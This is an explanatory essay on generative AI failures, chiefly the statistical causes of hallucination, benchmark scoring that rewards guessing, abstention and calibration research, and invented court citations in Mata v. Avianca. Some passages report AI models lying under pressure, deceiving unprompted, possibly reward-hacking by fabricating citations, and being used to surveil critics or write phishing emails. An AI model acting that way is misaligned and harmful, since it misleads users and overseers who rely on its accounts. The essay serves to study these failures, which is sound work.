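# Hallucination, Bias Amplification, and Misuse for Surveillance or Manipulation in Generative AI

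## The four failures and how generative models produce their output

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns in its training data. Familiar examples include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in daily life by early 2026, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts advised on.

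Lists of generative AI's risks often include four problems. In hallucination, a system presents something false as fact. In bias amplification, it shows a social stereotype more strongly than its training data does. People may also use it for surveillance, to watch and identify others, or for manipulation, to deceive and steer them. The first two problems are faults in the output, while the last two are things people do, often with output that has no faults.

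### How models produce text and pictures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, gives the example "The dog barks at the", where the next word might be "cat" or "postman" and a random component chooses between them. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

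P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for whether the text is true.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training also gives each word a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. "Dog" and "cat" might be close together on a dimension related to being a pet but far apart on one related to sounds, so the network gives "dogs bark" a higher probability than "cats bark".

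After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not yet work well as an assistant, so developers train it further. In one method, people rate its answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. In another, the model works on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics or code, and the training rewards correct solutions. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. All this training changes which continuations are likely, but the model still chooses one token after another. Developers then build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters that block some requests, so they can sometimes fix a fault without changing the model.

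Much of the output is true because true sentences are common in the training data. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" occurs far more often than "The capital of France is Berlin". But a likely sentence can still be false. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) imagined a model whose training data contain the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may well give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", although both training sentences are true and nobody wrote that she owns one. Real training data make the problem worse because they include novels, jokes and deliberate falsehoods. Some sentences, like "Obama is president", are true only at certain times.

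Most image generators use a different method, called diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to predict the noise, so that software can subtract it. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, guided by a list of numbers that a separate component produces from the caption. Some newer generators instead build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model adds tokens. A caption leaves most details of the picture unspecified. "A nurse at work" doesn't give the nurse's sex, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show a particular person, so the network fills in these details based on the pictures that had similar captions in training.

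### An everyday example of each failure

In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. ChatGPT described the misstep, the laughing onlookers, the photographers, and Major climbing out soaked with a good-natured smile. There is no record of this event. The answer is a hallucination, a false statement that is plausible and detailed and shows no sign of doubt. This example is harmless, but Weidinger and colleagues imagined a dangerous one, in which a chatbot tells a traveller that people in the UK drive on the right.

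To illustrate bias amplification, suppose that 70 of every 100 training pictures captioned "nurse" show a woman. An image generator that shows a woman in 70 of every 100 pictures of nurses reproduces this imbalance, while one that shows a woman in 95 amplifies it. A text generator can amplify an imbalance by always choosing the most probable next word instead of drawing at random, which turns a 70% association into a 100% one. Weidinger and colleagues point to this practice as one way a single majority view becomes entrenched. The fault lies in the pattern across many outputs, not in any individual picture. Anyone measuring it must first choose a reference, such as the training data or the workforce.

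A short request is enough to use a language model for surveillance. In Weidinger and colleagues' example, someone gives a model people's writing and asks it to flag any criticism of the government, and the model does so. Language models routinely sort text into categories, and a few samples can be enough to set up a new sorting task. States that wanted to read everybody's messages used to need enormous numbers of human analysts.

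In the example of manipulation, someone posing as a relative emails "Susan" about a birthday present for Chris to get her bank details. A language model can write thousands of these emails, each about a different birthday, and continue the exchange when Susan replies. Weidinger and colleagues also described a subtler method, in which a manipulator trains a model to imitate a person using their past messages, tests arguments on the model, and sends the person the best one.

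### Failure modes, malfunction and misuse

In engineering, a "failure mode" is a specific way in which something fails. An electrical relay, for example, may fail to open its contacts on demand, or fail to close them. In failure mode and effects analysis, which reliability engineers developed in the 1950s, the analyst lists a component's functions, works out how each can fail, and then looks for the cause and effect of each failure.

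Hallucination fits this scheme easily, because a chatbot's function is to answer questions and a confident false answer is one way it can fail. Bias amplification fits too, although people may disagree about what a correct set of pictures would look like. Surveillance fits badly, because if an official asks for every post that criticises the government and gets them all, the analyst has no fault to record. The same is true when a scam email persuades its target.

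What counts as a failure depends largely on which functions the analyst lists at the start. A developer who lists "refuse to help track dissidents" can count it as a safeguard failure when the model helps, but an agency that builds its own tool to track dissidents would never list that function.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, define a "sociotechnical failure mode" more widely, as any way in which a system, its makers, its users or the society around it brings harm or risk to somebody. This definition covers malicious use as well as hallucination. They classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most came from how people used the system, and that most harmed people other than the user. These proportions are weak evidence of how common each failure is, because the databases record single events that somebody noticed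 and reported, such as scams. Li and colleagues warn that their data are unlikely to include harms that build up over time. A slow drift in how pictures portray nurses would be such a harm. Their definition seems the better one for counting harms, but it is less useful for choosing a fix, because making a model more accurate does not stop a person who wants accurate output for a bad purpose.

The distinction between malfunction and misuse is more useful for that. A malfunction causes unintended harm because the system does not do what it should, whereas misuse is a person using a working system to cause harm. The review by Bengio and colleagues places fabricated information under malfunctions and manipulation under malicious use, and adds a third group for the effects of AI's spread through society. A model that makes fewer errors malfunctions less, but the same improvement can make it more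 useful to a scammer.

Real cases do not always fit a single failure mode. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, wrote 24 short scenarios, each meant to illustrate one failure mode, and had four specialists judge each scenario. For three scenarios, at least half of the specialists disagreed with the intended label, and for four others, most identified another failure mode that also applied. In one scenario, a lawyer copies a chatbot's research into court filings without checking it. This scenario is labelled "improper use", but if the research is false, the model has also malfunctioned.

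In cases like the lawyer's, a false output often leads to harm through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people stop checking the better model and miss its errors. A human-like manner probably adds to the problem. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which people found information more credible when it came from more human-like chatbots, and note that the effect does not depend on mistaking the chatbot for a person.

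General awareness of the problem may not protect people much. In 2025, Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans using 24 scenarios. Respondents were widely aware that chatbots make things up, but much less aware of earlier problems in how developers collect and use data, which are the source of a good part of bias.

### Where the lists came from

Many later lists of risks derive from the taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind. They finished it in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It sets out 21 risks of language models in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and harms from automation, unequal access and environmental costs. They labelled risks "observed" if there was already good evidence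 of them and "anticipated" if there was not. The four failures included risks of both kinds.

| Failure | Area in the 2021 taxonomy | Mechanism | Status in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Misinformation harms | The model gives false or misleading text a high probability | Observed |
| Bias amplification | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model mirrors unjust patterns in its training data | Observed |
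| Surveillance | Malicious uses | People use the model in order to cause harm | Anticipated |
| Manipulation | Malicious uses | People use the model in order to cause harm | Anticipated |

Manipulation also falls under human-computer interaction, because a chatbot that people trust can nudge them or draw out private information even when no outsider is misusing it. So from the start, manipulation could be either a malfunction or a form of misuse.

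A shorter version followed in 2022. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many earlier lists of risks, used that version as its starting framework, partly because it was among the most cited. Li and colleagues based their catalogue of harms partly on a later taxonomy by Weidinger and other co-authors that covers generative AI in general. So when several current lists name the same four failures, these are not independent discoveries.

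### The quarrel over the word "hallucination"

Before chatbots became popular, researchers on automatic summaries used "hallucination" more narrowly, to mean a summary that does not match its source document. Even a true statement could be a hallucination if the source did not contain it. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) describes how the meaning changed after the release of ChatGPT and came to vary between applications.

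The definition of "hallucination" is still not settled. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish confident errors from expressions of uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. A method meant to detect hallucinations may therefore mostly detect uncertain answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe".

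Kim and colleagues propose classifying a model's wrong answer by asking the question again in about ten different wordings that add no hints. If any wording brings out the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know that it was Noah. If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. If every answer is wrong but at least one expresses doubt, they do not count the error as a hallucination. The existing remedies they tried worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The labels depend on which wordings are tried, since another wording might have brought out the right answer.

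Other critics dislike the metaphor itself, because to hallucinate is to perceive something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. Some, including the US standards body NIST, prefer "confabulation", a clinical word for the false memories that some patients produce without intending to deceive. But *Confabulation* (2024) acknowledges that both words are human analogies from psychiatry, and that researchers often use them interchangeably. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

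The bluntest proposal, which Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* presents to general readers, is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to mean speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Fisher partly agrees, arguing that language models can bullshit because they can answer factual questions without first checking whether the answer is true, but that they need not if they have suitable safeguards. As evidence, Fisher cites the question about John Major's pond. When Fisher repeated it in November 2023, ChatGPT replied that it knew of no such incident. One question asked on two dates is thin evidence, and Fisher does not know what OpenAI had changed, but the result suggests that the fault is not a fixed property of the technology.

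A hallucination is not a lie under the usual definition, which requires a speaker to say something they believe is false so that someone else will believe it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that the listener accept it, and an inaccuracy as a false belief. To find the model's belief, they ask it neutrally, several times, about a plain fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%), and count the answer as a belief only if it stays consistent. Then they put the model in a situation with a motive to say otherwise. A model that answers "above" when asked neutrally but "below" under pressure has lied. If it answers "below" both times, it is wrong, and if it also shows no doubt, it has hallucinated.

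*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) draws the same line with probabilities:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

The intent in these experiments comes from the instructions, which may tell the model to mislead or to act as a salesperson who must sell by any means. When a person gives such instructions in earnest, the resulting false text is a case of misuse rather than a malfunction, because the model did what it was told.

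It is harder to say whether a model can have intentions of its own. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into their scenarios and do not test for it separately. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception without reference to intent, as any misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. This approach comes from research on animal behaviour, where intent is similarly hard to establish.

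## Why language models hallucinate: the statistical argument of 2025 and its tests

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of them worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining leads a model to produce false statements even if its training text contains none, and that most of the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature the following spring and added an experiment on four commercial models.

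"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses Adam Kalai's birthday as its running example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### From writing text to judging it

Some models never make errors like this, which makes it hard to prove that a model must. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything is never wrong, and neither is one that only copies error-free training texts. But both do badly at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the training text as a whole. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that matches these probabilities reasonably well will make certain kinds of error.

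The argument uses a reduction, a proof that one task is at least as hard as another. Here, writing valid text is shown to be at least as hard as judging whether a given text is valid, so if the judging is hard, the writing will contain errors.

Take all the plausible texts and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Let p be the probabilities of the training text, which by assumption contains no errors, and let p̂ be the model's probabilities. For the judging task, toss a coin. On heads, draw a valid text from p, and on tails, pick one of the errors at random. The judge has to say which kind of text it is. A language model can do this without extra training if we take its probability for the text and call the text valid when that probability is above 1/|E|. The theorem is then:

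err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is p̂(E), the share of the model's output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of texts that the model mislabels in the judging task ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors.
- δ is the difference between p̂(T) and p(T), where T is the set of texts above the cut-off.

In the proof, the judge can mislabel a text in two ways. First, it can accept a false text because the model gives that text a probability above the cut-off. Such a text comes up in the judging task with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. Second, the judge can reject valid texts because their probabilities are at or below the cut-off. These texts make up some share of the training text, and a model that matches the training text must put about the same share of its own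 output at or below the cut-off. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of that share must be errors.

For example, suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text, and texts about birthdays always give a date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"), so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. The model has no information about the right date, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one. It classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid texts incorrectly, which makes err_iiv 0.5. Nothing lies above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 99%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

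The theorem sets no positive minimum error rate for a model that always says "I don't know". Such a model puts all its probability on an answer that never occurs in this training text, so δ is 1 and the right-hand side is negative.

The argument depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a weak measure of miscalibration. Calibration usually means that stated confidence matches accuracy, but δ only compares how often the model's favoured texts occur in its output and in the training text. They argue that pretraining keeps δ small because it minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the favoured texts by some constant, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower that average. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. OpenAI's measurements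 of GPT-4 fit the argument, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

According to the theorem, errors will be common wherever valid outputs are hard to tell from invalid ones. Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they cannot work out a birthday they have not seen, since there is no pattern to infer it from.

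To estimate how many such facts a model will lack, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate:

sr = |S|/N

N is the number of training examples, and S is the set of questions that the training text answers exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of every 100 birthday mentions concern people who come up only once, then about 20 of the next 100 mentions will probably concern people who have not come up at all. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. In this theory, the unavoidable errors concern people the training text never mentions, and the people mentioned once are used only to estimate the error rate.

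The full theorem is less tidy. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which for birthdays is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, a δ of zero and 100 million training examples, this guarantees an error rate of 18%. With one million examples it guarantees less than 8%, so the round figure of 20% is only good for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, which means that the bound can't be improved much.

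The theorem assumes that each question has a single right answer, that this answer is random and independent of all the others, and that it can be written in only one way. Some real facts break the independence assumption, such as the shared birthday of twins. Kalai and colleagues argue that realistic training data would mostly make hallucination worse, because they contain errors and state the same fact in many ways. The theorem also builds on a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala, which has its own assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the older bound is uninformative once the training set is large compared with the number of unseen statements, and that removing this limit requires a further assumption about how probable the facts are.

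The paper's best-known result, the bound based on the singleton rate, does not predict a notorious kind of hallucination, invented book and article references. Real references tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues reply that their bound is only a minimum. They also suggest, plausibly, that models invent references because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

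"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also attributes letter-counting errors to poor models. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as individual letters. More training text about the word wouldn't obviously have helped V3, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, one.

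### Why a test-taker should guess

Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist through post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, because of how tests award points. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Under plain accuracy a guess earns 0.6 points on average, while abstention earns 0, so the model should guess. It should guess even at a birthday, with a chance of 1 in 365. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same 60% guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model does better to abstain. In general, if q is the chance of being right and L is the penalty, the expected score is:

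q − (1 − q) × L

This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 therefore makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as in the Nature version.)

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

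"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the main tests, since a few specialist hallucination tests will not outweigh them. It also proposes stating the scoring rule in each question, for instance that a mistake loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The paper's term for this is an "open rubric". Some national exams have penalised errors for years. The proposal is new in telling the model the penalty, so that it can abstain more often when the penalty is higher.

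OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For the paper's Nature version, Kalai and colleagues repeated the test on the same models, first in the usual way and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 figures | GPT-5-mini (thinking) | 22% | 26% | 52% |
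| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Repeat, no scoring rule given | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Repeat, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy in the first two comparisons, although it gives about three times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini has higher accuracy. The last rows also show that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. When it had to guess, its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right. If we subtract 1 point for each wrong answer in OpenAI's 2025 figures, GPT-5-mini scores −4 and o4-mini −51, while a model that abstained on every question would score 0.

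### Would different scoring change what developers do?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests a step in this argument, namely whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from using a technique that reduces hallucination. With this technique, a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

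When the question stated no scoring rule, the technique reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%, so a developer judging by accuracy would drop the technique. When the question stated the rule, the technique improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The gains at zero penalty were small (Gemini 3 Pro rose from 71% to 73%), and they aren't fully comparable with the other results because the procedure was different. A model told to guess can't abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead.

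Stating the rule helped even without the technique. At a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty increased, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all of them scored below zero without the technique, so each would have done better by never answering.

The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but it does not show that this penalty is why today's models hallucinate. Showing that would require evidence of how developers choose between models and training methods, and the paper's evidence on this is indirect. Google and OpenAI publish results on many of these tests, so they presumably care about them.

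Hallucination may have other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about tests but adds that training rewards may favour long and confident answers, which would push a model towards detailed fabrications. Users' preferences may contribute too. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. If so, new scoring rules on leaderboards would remove only part of the pressure on models to answer confidently. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so a test that always states it is less like real use.

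*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the most direct test of the incentive account so far. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. To people who don't check, an answer with invented references looks as well supported as one with real references, so training a model on their ratings might teach it to invent references. Naboulsi publicly registered the predictions and methods before running any model, which makes it hard to adjust a hypothesis to fit the results.

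Naboulsi put 900 questions from law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models at different stages of training. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no source at all, so any citation for these was invented. The fabrication rate was 56.7% after post-training, compared with 4.8% in the base models. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models but not in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. A separate condition asked for longer answers without mentioning citations, and the results suggest that length was not the main cause.

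But Naboulsi's key prediction failed, both with twelve models and after adding three more. Naboulsi predicted that the increase in fabrication would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, as it should be if training has rewarded fabrication. A model that fabricates only because it cannot retrieve the source should instead do about equally badly on obscure sources and nonexistent ones. The twelve-model design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so the first result alone would be weak evidence, but the estimate from fifteen models was slightly negative.

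Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. Ordinary instruction-following could explain much of the result, because the post-trained models were asked for citations. The low rate in base models also fits poorly with a theory that starts with pretraining, though a base model that seldom writes citations has few chances to invent one. The absolute rates may be too high, because the AI judge that looked up each citation sometimes failed to find real works, and only one person checked its labels. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect on fabrication.

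### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several well-known papers and articles argue that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, which defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's answers and the correct ones and shows that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. The paper concludes that, if the proof is correct, the practical aim should be to manage hallucination and be open about it rather than to eliminate it.

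Kalai and colleagues disagree that hallucinations are inevitable. Their counterexample is a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem applies only to models that closely match the training text, and developers need not keep a model in that state after pretraining. OpenAI also says hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

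Both sides can be right because they are talking about different systems, which Imamura distinguishes. Some sets of yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer all of them correctly. The classic example is whether a given program will ever stop running. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that a system that must answer every such question will sometimes be wrong. A system that may abstain can avoid all errors by always abstaining, but that would make it useless, so what matters is how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong.

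Imamura shows that this number has limits too. In a standard formal theory of arithmetic, some statements can be proved, some can be disproved, and some can be neither proved nor disproved. No program can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory does settle. This obstacle disappears for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

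*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) finds a related trade-off for systems that generate text instead of answering yes or no. Reducing their errors can also reduce their breadth, the fraction of all valid texts they can produce. For any non-zero hallucination rate, there are collections of languages for which a system must hallucinate at least that often, however little breadth we require.

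These are worst-case results, and Imamura says the theorem does not estimate how often real models hallucinate. A chatbot can avoid inventing a birthday without solving an undecidable problem. For everyday facts, hallucination looks avoidable in principle if the model leaves some questions unanswered, but in practice it is hard to get the model to abstain on the right ones.

### How a model comes to answer about an unfamiliar name

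The statistical theory treats a model as a set of probabilities and does not explain what happens inside the network when the model answers a question or declines to. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They looked for "features", patterns of activity in the network that correspond to a concept, and switched some on or off to see what changed.

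The researchers found that features linked to being unable to answer were active by default when a user asked a question, and that features that respond to familiar names suppressed them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball, since the familiar name turned off the default. The default stayed on for "Michael Batkin", a made-up name, and the model declined to answer. When the researchers then artificially activated the familiar-name features, the model said that Batkin played chess.

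A similar error can occur without interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he had not written. Apparently the name was familiar enough to turn off the default even though the model could not recall a paper by him. On this account, the risky questions are about people and things of which a model has only partial knowledge. OpenAI's post gives a compatible example: a small model with no knowledge of Māori can say so, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

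This finding covers a single model and a handful of prompts, and the researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It still matters to the dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable, because it shows that a trained model can contain a working mechanism for abstention and identifies a specific way that mechanism fails.

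### Training models to abstain or to state their confidence

If the scoring of tests encourages guessing, the obvious next step is to change the reward in training. In 2025 Damani and colleagues did this by having a model give a confidence q along with each answer. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They subtracted a penalty for misjudged confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

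Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose again that the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60%, its reward is 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, or 0.36 on average. If it reports 90%, the average falls to 0.27. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by giving the most probable answer and reporting that answer's true probability. Damani and colleagues found that training with this reward made models much better calibrated without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions outside the training set, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

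Good calibration alone doesn't remove hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong would still be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 0% confidence. For calibration to help, either users must act on the stated confidence or a rule must withhold answers below some threshold, and many users ignore low-confidence warnings.

Other ways of encouraging abstention give mixed results. In Naboulsi's study, openly available models of 8 to 72 billion parameters almost never abstained when a line in the prompt allowed it, but the much larger models in the Nature experiment did respond to a stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. Web search helps, but when it finds nothing useful, an accuracy score still rewards a guess.

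### How often current models hallucinate

A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on how the rate is defined. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer.

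Scores have risen fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. The table compares it with two models near the top of Artificial Analysis' earlier 2026 rankings. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and net score, so they may be off by a few points.

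| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores, so the rows may not be strictly comparable. Still, the share of wrong answers fell by about two thirds from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5.2, and most of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, left no more questions unanswered than Fable 5.1 did. When it doesn't give the correct answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it abstains.

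Other models abstain far more. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, meaning they almost always decline or answer only in part when they don't have the full answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third at 8%. In an earlier ranking, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. These results fit OpenAI's claim that a small model can know its limits. They also show why nobody should choose a model by its hallucination rate alone, since a model that can answer very few questions and declines the rest will score extremely well.

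The same trade-off appears in system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so its accuracy is higher but its net score is slightly lower. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, answered cautiously on a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of its system card, the model answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time.

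OpenAI reports a fall in the hallucination rate from 12.2% to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web (2026). Such figures are hard to interpret without details of the test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra system card gives "barely any details" about the company's internal hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of questions.

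## Invented citations in court filings

Court filings are one of the few settings where people routinely check a chatbot's output against a reliable record. Lawyers in common-law countries cite earlier decisions by volume and page to support their arguments, and opposing lawyers have good reason to look them up. If a language model invented a decision, they will find either nothing or a different case on that page.

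### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who wrote Mata's reply, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

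Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and believed was a "super search engine". According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz first asked it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it gave general statements but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, then for "specific holdings in federal cases", and then for "more cases". Castel wrote that ChatGPT responded by making up cases.

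These requests were all worded as if helpful cases existed, although Avianca's lawyers later pointed out that Mata had cited no existing authority for the argument. The requests resemble those in Naboulsi's experiment, where asking for citations sharply increased fabrication.

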